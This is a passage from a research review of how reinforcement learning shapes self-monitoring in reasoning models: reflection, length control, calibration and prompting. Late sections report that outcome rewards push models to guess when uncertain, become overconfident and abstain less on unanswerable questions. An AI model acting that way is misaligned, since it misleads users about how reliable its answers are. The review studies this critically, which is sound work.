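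The grader also does some of the monitoring for the base model, because it has the answer and can pick out any correct attempt. A model with only one attempt has to check its own work. The solver described earlier, which succeeds on 20% of its tries and checks them imperfectly, reaches 66% accuracy when it can try up to ten times within one answer. Ten separate tries with a perfect grader would give a pass@10 of 89%. A model that learns to check and retry narrows the gap between its pass@1 and its pass@k, and Yue's team took that pattern as evidence against new reasoning.

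Pass@k can fall even when a model gets better at controlling its reasoning. A model that nearly always chooses the method that usually works will do better on most problems but miss the few that need a method it has stopped trying.

Pass@k is more informative about control when a solution requires several good decisions in a row. In the earlier example, which requires backtracking at three points, the base model has a 12% chance of success in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model usually succeeds within two. A rise in pass@1024 on such problems would be good evidence that training had made backtracking reliable enough to reach new solutions. The string, circuit and invented-language tasks don't require backtracking, so improvements on them are evidence of new combinations of steps rather than better monitoring.

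## Whether reflection corrects mistakes

A second look raises accuracy only if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Reinforcement learning could make second looks more common without meeting this condition. Researchers often find that traces with reflection are less accurate than those without it, but models also reflect more when they are already likely to answer wrongly, which biases the comparison. Experiments that force, remove or provoke a second look avoid this bias. Some show a modest benefit and others show almost none.

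### Changes of approach in a million traces

The largest comparison is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. They also trained the smallest model on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which gave over a million traces. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which the model changed its approach partway through. This measure is narrower than reflection because it excludes cases where the model rechecks a sum and carries on.

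The researchers define an "aha" moment for a given problem at training checkpoint $k$. Write $P_i(\checkmark)$ for the model's success rate on the problem at checkpoint $i$, and $P_i(S)$ for the share of its traces that contain a shift. The definition has three conditions:

$$P_i(\checkmark)<\delta_1\ \text{ and }\ P_i(S)<\delta_2\ \text{ for all } i<k,\qquad P_k(\checkmark\mid S)-P_k(\checkmark)>\delta_3$$

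The model must have failed on the problem at every earlier checkpoint, its earlier traces on that problem must rarely have contained a shift, and its current traces with a shift must be correct more often than its current traces overall. The thresholds $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ set how strict each condition is.

Only 1.8% of samples met all three conditions. But this doesn't show that useful self-correction is rare, because the second condition excludes problems on which the model has been correcting itself all along. A lucky answer can also qualify as insight under this definition. With eight answers per problem and $\delta_3$ barely above zero, one right answer with a shift and seven wrong answers without one would satisfy the third condition.

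Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.3% of traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. Most of this gap comes from pooling the three tasks, because about 83% of the shifts were in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
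|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, shifts are associated with lower accuracy in all three models, and the researchers found no stage of training at which shifts became reliably helpful. The crossword result is unclear, because accuracy was 10 points higher with a shift in one of the paper's analyses and 6 points lower in another with the same number of crossword traces.

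We also can't infer much about models like R1-Zero, because the training was so limited. The smallest model trained for 1,000 steps and the paper evaluates the larger ones at 500, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 4 to 8 points, and Rush Hour accuracy stayed near zero. If training barely improves a model's reasoning, we shouldn't expect it to improve self-correction much either. The paper reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1 itself, but R1 scored only about 50% on MATH-500, far below its usual level, so the test conditions probably handicapped it.

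### Why reflection can look harmful

Models reflect more on harder problems, and this alone can make traces with reflection less accurate than traces without it. Suppose that half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the model reflects in 10% of traces, and reflection raises its accuracy from 90% to 95%. On hard ones, it reflects in 60% of traces, and reflection raises its accuracy from 20% to 30%. The traces with reflection are then right 39% of the time and those without 68%, even though reflection helps on both kinds of problem.

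Comparing traces on the same problem removes this effect. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made this comparison for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics, and the accuracy gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so differences between problems account for more than half of the original gap.

The remaining gap still doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may reflect more often on attempts that have gone wrong. Suppose that 60% of its attempts at a problem start out right. It reflects on 10% of these and on 50% of the wrong ones, fixes 30% of the wrong ones it reflects on, and never makes a right one wrong. Reflection then raises its overall accuracy from 60% to 66%, yet traces with reflection are right only 46% of the time, compared with 73% for the others. If the model got better at monitoring and stopped reflecting on right attempts, the accuracy of its reflective traces would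 fall to 30%, lower than if it reflected at random.

The same problem affects the best-known test of R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues, who found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model, took MATH questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This is weak evidence against reflection, since a model that reflected mainly on attempts that were already going wrong could easily produce the same result. Reflection also can't raise accuracy much on questions that R1-Zero nearly always gets right. Liu and colleagues conclude only that reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and they leave aside whether it helped the model explore during training.

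### Forcing a second look

A fairer test is to make the model reconsider whether or not it would have done so unprompted. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected an answer to each problem, then queried the model again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 8.4 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. That gain is the average over all the mathematics traces, although the paper's introduction links it to high uncertainty. The gain was larger for the fifth of traces in which the model's choice of tokens was most uncertain. It was only 0.5 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour.

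The second pass corrected 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled 23% of the right ones (23,500), so the model was poor at recognising which answers to keep. Accuracy rose because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong, which left more answers to correct than to spoil.

Some of the gain may not come from reconsidering. "Let's think this through step by step" is close to a standard prompt for better reasoning, and irrelevant text in the prompt raised another small Qwen model's score by 19 points. A second pass with a neutral cue would show how much the request to reconsider adds. Still, the experiment shows that these models could solve more problems than they did on the first pass, and that their spontaneous shifts left much of that ability unused.

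### Reflections that confirm the first answer

Long traces often continue after reaching an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied these continuations in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its choices. The researchers counted everything between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

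Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers are already right and a good check should confirm them. The number of errors that remain is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it scored 80.9% on average, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500 it removed more than half, cutting the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. These reductions may be slightly overstated, since a small model detected the first answer and could have stopped some traces too early. The gain also took a lot of extra text, since stopping at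 the first answer used 30% fewer tokens.

Reinforcement learning seems to have done little to improve these late checks. Kang and colleagues tested two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so neither is a case of zero RL.

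But a model may correct itself before it gives its first answer. Even when the researchers stopped it at its first answer, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,600 tokens per problem, which is long enough to notice errors and abandon approaches. Any correction it made in that text counts towards the first answer's accuracy, so reinforcement learning might have improved self-correction in the middle of a solution without this method detecting it.

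Training on successful corrections didn't help either, apparently because imitating corrections doesn't teach a model to recognise its own mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces for the same 6,000 problems, using sets in which between none and all of the traces turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models' chance of correcting a wrong answer didn't change consistently, staying between 5% and 6% for the Llama model and around 4% for the Qwen model.

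### Banning the words

If reflection markers such as "wait" start useful checks, banning them should reduce accuracy. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it practically impossible for models to write 17 such words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify".

Accuracy changed little in three models trained partly by reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B went from 66.7% to 68.0%, Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 59.3% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 66.7% to 64.4%. Their traces became 14–31% shorter. The exam has only 30 problems and the researchers ran it a few times per model, so these differences amount to a handful of answers. The reasoning as a whole still mattered, since QwQ-32B fell to 40.0% when the researchers used a prompt that tries to skip the thinking stage.

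The models still checked their work when the words were banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and tested its answer in both original equations. With the words allowed, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment shows that the words are unnecessary and that some of the checking is redundant, but not that all checking is useless.

Smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained to imitate a larger model's traces, lost more than 12 points on the same exam. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained by imitation depend on the words more than models trained by reinforcement learning do. Size could also explain the difference, since the smaller models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion.

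*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also found that discouraging words like "wait" shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy. Inserting a single "wait" made the word up to 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. Some uses of "wait" may therefore be prompted by an earlier "wait" rather than by a problem in the reasoning.

### Whether the words follow doubt

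Even if a model doesn't need the word "wait", the word might still reflect what is happening inside it. For *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its internal activity partway through a trace. In 215 of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others.

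This is evidence that such remarks are not merely stylistic, but it is weaker than the paper's abstract implies by claiming that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. They were about twice as common, and they also appeared when the model's answer seemed settled. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times with no change in the probe's confidence. The comparison also has a selection effect, because traces with less confidence probably come from harder questions. R1 might therefore write "wait" when a question looks hard, without detecting any change in its own belief.

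Boppana and colleagues therefore examined the timing. R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a sudden shift in the probe's prediction as at other times on the general-knowledge questions, but not on graduate-level science questions. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, tended to reconsider before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window. So doubt and reflection are linked across whole traces, but not consistently from step to step.

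*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on R1's traces were less certain of their wording in reflective sentences. This is a weak sign of doubt about the answer, since a model could be unsure how to phrase a remark but sure of its mathematics. But in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics traces, shifts were less common when the model was more uncertain.

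### Planting an error

The strongest evidence that reflection responds to mistakes comes from an experiment in *Inherited, Not Invented*. Researchers took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a reflection marker within two sentences. The two versions differ only in the error, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain a difference in the response.

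The hit rate, $H$, is the share of flawed versions after which the marker appears. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share for correct versions. A model that wrote "wait" after everything would have a perfect hit rate and would detect nothing, so the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes zero and 84% becomes about one. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the marker separates flawed steps from correct ones, and is zero if the marker appears equally often after both. The criterion, $c$, measures how strong the evidence of an error must be before the model writes the marker.

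| OLMo-3 7B, "wait" only | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Zero RL made models write "wait" more readily and made the word a better indicator of errors. The researchers had instead predicted that it would become less connected with errors as it became more common. A lower criterion for writing "wait" would, by itself, have made the word more common both after errors and in their absence, without changing $d'$. The rise in $d'$ is therefore evidence that an outcome reward improved a simple form of monitoring.

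Most uses of "wait" could still be false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error, 21% of the base model's uses and 24% of the trained model's would follow an actual error. The trained model would catch many more errors, but its "wait" would be only a slightly more reliable sign of a mistake than the base model's.

Reinforcement learning changed $d'$ much less when OLMo-3 had already gone through fine-tuning on reasoning traces and then preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. For all reflection markers together, $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Under zero RL, it rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

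The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to detect than a model's own misconceptions. It also measures only whether the model flags an error, not whether it then fixes it. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that fixing an error is often harder than flagging it, at least after a model has settled on an answer.

### Why useless reflection can survive

False alarms and repeated checks may persist because an outcome reward does not directly penalize them. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to a vestigial organ. Training can reinforce a sentence that did nothing to produce the right answer, and once the sentence is equally common in right and wrong answers, the reward does not discourage it. A check could also be useful early in training and remain after the model no longer needs it.

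The essay's main test uses a model trained to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and calls the reasoning vestigial. If guessing would be right half the time, however, the model kept only 48–63% of its advantage over guessing, so the reasoning may still have helped it follow the rule. The task is also simple enough to do without written steps, unlike competition mathematics.

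Training sometimes removes useless text. In the experiment that taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait", GRPO removed the word completely. When the researchers used "Next" instead, GRPO reduced it to 12% of its starting rate. This doesn't show that either word was harmful in itself, since training could have favoured answers written in another style. A penalty on length would probably remove more of the useless text, as the essay's author accepts.

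## Whether models judge their own progress and decide how long to think

A model that monitors its reasoning well should stop early on easy problems and keep going on hard ones as long as it is making progress. It should also recognise when it is failing or doesn't know the answer.

### When more thinking is worth its price

The value-of-computation rule shows what a good choice of length would look like. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and every 1,000 tokens subtract 1 point. The chances in this table are invented.

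| Tokens used | Chance of being right, easy problem | Chance of being right, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 98.5% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% | 60% |
| 16,000 | 98.5% | 66% |

On the easy problem, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gains 0.4 points but adds a penalty of 1 point, so the model should stop at 1,000. On the hard problem, it should continue to 8,000 tokens, because the last 4,000 gain 15 points and add a penalty of 4. It should stop there, because going on to 16,000 would gain 6 points and add a penalty of 8. An outcome reward doesn't penalize tokens up to the length limit, so the model would do best to use all 16,000 tokens on the hard problem and would lose no reward by running far past 4,000 on the easy one.

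A model shouldn't always think longer about harder problems. If its chance of solving a problem is 1% after 1,000 tokens and 2% after 16,000, it should give up at once. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models of different sizes, which gave their longest answers to problems of medium difficulty and shorter ones to the easiest and hardest. Short answers to complex problems, which *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as a fault, are a fault only if more thinking would have helped. To find out whether it would have, researchers have to compare long and short answers to the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this with three Qwen3 models and found that the effect of length on accuracy depends on the question's difficulty.

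### Length inertia

In Ring-Zero's zero RL, the model did not learn to keep its responses short. Tang and colleagues found that their 104-billion-parameter model's answers to simple questions it had solved at the first attempt kept getting longer as training continued, which they call "length inertia". They also compared runs with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit nearly doubled the average response length but raised the reward only marginally, and they conclude that the model uses whatever length it is allowed.

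This is good evidence that the model wastes tokens, but weaker evidence that it doesn't adjust the length of its answers to difficulty. The average length can double because every answer doubles or because the answers to hard problems become much longer. As the model improves, the questions it gets right at the first attempt may also include more hard ones, which would raise the average even if no individual answer grew. Following a fixed set of easy questions through training would show whether the answers to those questions also get longer.

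Problems the model always solves can't cause the growth in length, because their advantages are all zero. The extra length must carry over from problems the model still sometimes fails. An outcome reward does nothing to reverse this carryover, so "inertia" is a fair name for it.

Even whether the model stopped after its answer depended on the reward. In one run, Tang and colleagues used a loose format rule that required only a marked section of thinking. The model began adding endless garbled text after its answer, so its responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule, which gave credit only to responses that ended after the answer, prevented this.

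### Two accounts of how the loss affects length

Tang and colleagues attribute length inertia to summing the loss, which made answers longer, while dividing the loss by answer length did not. Liu and colleagues, who found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model, seem to claim the opposite. They blame dividing by length for making wrong answers longer under GRPO.

A small example helps reconcile them. Suppose a group contains two right answers, one short and one long, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

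| Answer | Push on each token, summed loss | Push on each token, divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | +1 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | −0.00025 |

The summed loss gives a long right answer more total credit than a short one, but it also gives a long wrong answer more total blame. It should therefore favour length only where longer answers are right more often.

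Dividing each answer's loss by its length favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. These effects can offset each other, so average length can stay flat even with the bias that Liu and colleagues describe. The average should rise mainly on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

The summed loss is close to the correction that Liu and colleagues recommend, although they also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without their correction, answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Only the uncorrected run kept producing longer answers after the reward began to level off. The correction therefore doesn't prevent growth that comes with better performance. Ring-Zero's runs used a much larger model, higher length limits and a different treatment of rare tokens, any of which could explain why the summed loss led to so much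 more growth there.

Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. Each divided by answer length, although PPO as originally defined does not. Two of the five came from early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. Longer answers in those projects therefore don't by themselves show that the models had learned when thinking helps.

### Who chooses the length

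Tang and colleagues switched to the length-divided loss in Ring-Zero's second stage of reinforcement learning to stop the growth. But the model still had only one mode, with the same token limit for every question, so they added a third stage. They sorted the training questions into three levels of difficulty and gave each level its own token limit (4,000, 16,000 or 64,000) and its own system prompt, an instruction that precedes the question.

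| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

The high mode uses about 2.6 times as many tokens as the medium mode. This adds only 0.6 points on the AIME but 4.3 on the harder HMMT, so the extra thinking helps much more on some problems than on others. The developers sorted the questions during training, and afterwards the user picks the mode through the system prompt. The model therefore learned to work within three budgets but not to choose between them, which would require monitoring.

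A penalty on length puts a price on tokens directly. One of the rewards in *To Think or Not to Think* is

$$r=y-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $L_{\max}$ is a maximum length. This provides a signal on mastered problems, where an outcome reward provides none. Suppose that all eight answers to a question are right, and that half use 10% of the maximum and half use 20%. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so GRPO gives the shorter answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Those are the same advantages that separate right from wrong answers in an evenly split group.

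The same penalty can teach a model to give up on hard problems. If an attempt uses half the maximum length and succeeds 30% of the time, its average reward is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, while an immediate wrong answer gets about zero. *To Think or Not to Think* reports that the effects of training with length rewards did not match the usual assumptions about how to allocate tokens by difficulty.

Other methods therefore vary the incentive to reason briefly according to the problem. *PACE* (2026) describes two of them. AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose between thinking and answering directly, depending on difficulty. DAST sets a token budget for each problem and shapes the reward around it. DiPO, the method in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses the length of the model's own output as a sign of difficulty.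 This is risky if length inertia has already lengthened the answers to easy problems, because the method could then mistake them for hard ones.

AdaptThink comes closest to control in the psychologists' sense, because the model makes the choice itself. But all three methods add an objective about length or difficulty, so they are not evidence that an outcome reward alone teaches a model how long to think.

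### How people and models differ when they fail

Li and colleagues, who found nearly every element of human reasoning in models' traces, also compared models and people on 30 problems they wrote, none of which needs special expertise. Ten are story problems with a clear answer, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases. People thought aloud as they solved the problems, and 15 models each produced one trace per problem. GPT-4.1 scored every trace from 0 to 2 on each of the 28 elements, and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

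Most elements were more common in the models' traces than in people's. The two exceptions were both forms of monitoring or control. People more often took account of their circumstances and assessed what they knew or could do. In a problem about a friend who is slow to answer texts, one participant reasoned that the delay hurt because prompt replies were important to them, even if the friend meant nothing by it. OLMo-3 7B instead broke the situation down step by step, like an outside observer.

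People and models differed most clearly when the answer was wrong. People's average score for logical coherence fell from 1.81 in correct traces to 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' fell by only 0.18. People also spent more of their reasoning on monitoring and control when they failed (25%, compared with 17% when they succeeded), partly through remarks about being bad at that type of problem. The models' share did not change significantly. The models' verification score fell from 0.79 in correct traces to 0.21 in incorrect ones, more steeply than people's, which fell from 0.55 to 0.32. A reader would therefore find it harder to tell that an answer had gone wrong from a model's trace than from a person's.

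On open-ended problems, people managed their goals and assessed their own abilities slightly more than on the story problems, while models did both less. Models also checked their work much less than on the story problems, while people checked theirs about as much. Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves where an answer can be recomputed, and that this fits with training on rewards a program can verify.

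That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. More than half of the 15 models had learned from another model's traces, and the study included no base models, so it can't show what reinforcement learning changed. The averages also imply that about a fifth of the models' answers were wrong, compared with roughly three-fifths of people's, so the two groups may have failed on different problems. A language model graded the answers, and for problems without a fixed answer it used a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference, which could favour other models over people. A remark such as "I'm not good at this" is useful monitoring only if it changes what the person does next.

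*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models recognise a right answer when they have one. The researchers gave 38 models 201 Japanese children's riddles, which depend on puns, number words and the parts of written characters. On a subset of 120, people averaged 52.9% and reasoning models 17.6%, although GPT-5 scored within the range of uncertainty around the human average. The researchers then searched the traces of four models for cases where the right answer appeared but the final answer was wrong.

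| Model | Final answer right | Right answer in the trace, final answer wrong | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42 of 199 | 48 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 29 of 201 | 9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 of 201 | 35 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 72 of 194 | 48 | 39% |

If R1 had recognised the right answer every time it wrote it, its score would have risen from 21% to 45%. The 45% is an upper limit, because the search was for the literal answer, which could appear by chance in a long list of guesses or as an ordinary word. But riddles are a fair test of monitoring, since a solution usually seems obvious once someone points it out. A model has more ways to check a candidate answer in mathematics, so it could miss a smaller share of right answers there.

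### Confidence and abstention after reinforcement learning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. An outcome reward does not encourage calibration. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that such a reward gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing.

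The reward can be changed to make honesty pay. Suppose that a model also states a confidence $q$, and loses the squared difference between $q$ and the result (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong). If its true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. With a true chance of 30%, stating 30% costs 0.21 on average and stating 90% costs 0.57. Standard reinforcement learning has no such term.

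Several studies report that models become overconfident under standard reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy improved, but the model's average confidence rose throughout training, and a measure of overconfidence went from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase is modest, the exam has only 30 problems, and the model had already been through post-training. Other papers describe the same tendency as established, and one of them, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), adds that such training increases hallucination. The AIME result also fits the earlier finding that a model trained with GRPO greatly overestimated its own success rate.

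*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that probability to match the results. Accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and programming. The overconfidence therefore seems to come from the reward leaving out calibration, rather than from learning to solve harder problems.

Abstention is a more practical test, because the model has to act on its uncertainty. In June 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how often models declined questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information (*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*). They fine-tuned each model on about 9,500 mathematics traces, then applied GRPO with a reward for correct answers and a small one for format. The prompt did not mention abstaining. The F1 scores below combine the share of refusals that were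 justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

| Model | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 54.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.3 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics but lowered the abstention score of all four models. The drops for the Qwen models were small, and the researchers took only one answer per question, so some of the difference could be noise. All three Qwen models still finished with much higher abstention scores than they started with, because the earlier fine-tuning had raised their scores by more than reinforcement learning lowered them. The Llama model's score ended lower than it started. After training, even the best model refused fewer than half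 of the unanswerable questions.

As with backtracking, the effect of an outcome reward depends on what the model has already learned, so this loss isn't inevitable. When the researchers first trained the models to compare pairs of reasoning traces, the same reinforcement learning changed the Qwen models' scores by less than a point, and the Llama model lost 4.9 points instead of 14.9.

These results seem to conflict with the planted-error test, in which zero RL made OLMo-3 better at flagging mistakes. A likely explanation is that the reward improves monitoring only where monitoring leads to more right answers. Noticing an arithmetic slip can lead to a right answer, which is rewarded. Declining to answer was never rewarded for correctness in this training, because all the mathematics problems had answers. If this is right, the same training could make a model better at catching its own errors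 and worse at reporting that it is stuck.

### Information that models have but don't use

A model might have information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its answers. Liu and colleagues, whose review found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, describe studies in which probes could distinguish correct from incorrect responses using a model's internal activity. They also report that results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models gave one of the same three values in over 75% of responses. Confidence estimated from token probabilities tended to be a better guide to whether the answer was right. The studies used different models and tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a model whose stated confidence is poor may still have a better internal estimate.

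The review concludes that even when a model's internal activity predicts its performance, the model often fails to adapt its behaviour. In one case, a probe improved decisions about when to use a tool, but the researchers had to read the signal and apply it themselves, and the model did not use it to control its own behaviour.

Learning to reason also doesn't seem to improve self-assessment automatically. According to the review, Barkan and colleagues found that models predict their success on tasks better than chance, but that reasoning models predict it no better than other models. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning traces improved accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Their tests covered only digit manipulation, so the result may not hold for mathematics in general, where a long trace can include real checks.

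Findings on whether models track the length of their own reasoning are also mixed. The review reports that R1 failed simple monitoring tasks such as detecting the length of its own traces, while two smaller models trained on those traces had reliable internal estimates of their progress. The review suggests that the models may differ fundamentally, but the difference in tests may also matter, because a model can carry an estimate in its activity without being able to report it. Researchers could test whether a model uses such an estimate to decide when to stop by altering the estimate, as Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's plans, and checking whether the model finishes earlier or later.

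## Whether prompting or sampling can replace the training

People often say that reasoning models have learned to reason, whereas earlier models had to be prompted. That can mean any of three claims:

- The trained model reasons without an instruction to do so.
- No prompt could get the same performance from the base model.
- The model acquired the ability during reinforcement learning and lacked it before.

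These can come apart. A model might reason unprompted after training even though the right prompt would have worked just as well before it.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that models wrote out their own steps when the prompt contained worked solutions, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from the instruction "Let's think step by step". Prompting could therefore produce written reasoning well before o1 and R1. But when Xiang and colleagues prompted models to check their work, the models produced more admissions of error, and their accuracy didn't consistently improve.

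### Whether the trained model needs an instruction

Even in the best-known case of zero RL, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a template that included an instruction to reason before answering. In their experiments on replacing single tokens, Zhang and colleagues asked every model to "reason step by step" and ended the prompt with a marker that opens a passage of thinking. They also asked for step-by-step work in their training prompts.

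With the same standard instruction and one attempt at each of 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%, so training added something the instruction doesn't supply. But the experiment can't show how well the trained model would do without the instruction.

A trained model would probably still reason without a prompt that elicits reasoning, because training changes how it begins its responses. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained two base models for 300 steps with GRPO. The probability that OLMo-3 7B would open with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 4% to 58%. Both openings tend to lead into careful reasoning, which therefore depends less on the prompt after training.

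### Two tokens that match the training

If training mostly changes how a model opens its answer, supplying the opening might be enough. Wang and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They chose each model's opening without looking at any correct answers. They listed 20 openings the model was already likely to write, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, and picked the opening after which the answers agreed most.

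On MATH-500, the "Okay" opening raised OLMo-3 7B's accuracy from 42% to 78%. A released version of the model trained by zero RL scored 75%. The "Alright," opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version. Both models also improved on three other sets of math problems, including the 2024 AIME.

Longer answers don't fully explain the gain. Opening with "Okay" lengthened OLMo's answers from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings made them roughly twice that long and lowered accuracy. The "Okay" answers also remained more accurate when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length.

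Checking phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay", compared with 5% of those that began with "To". Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

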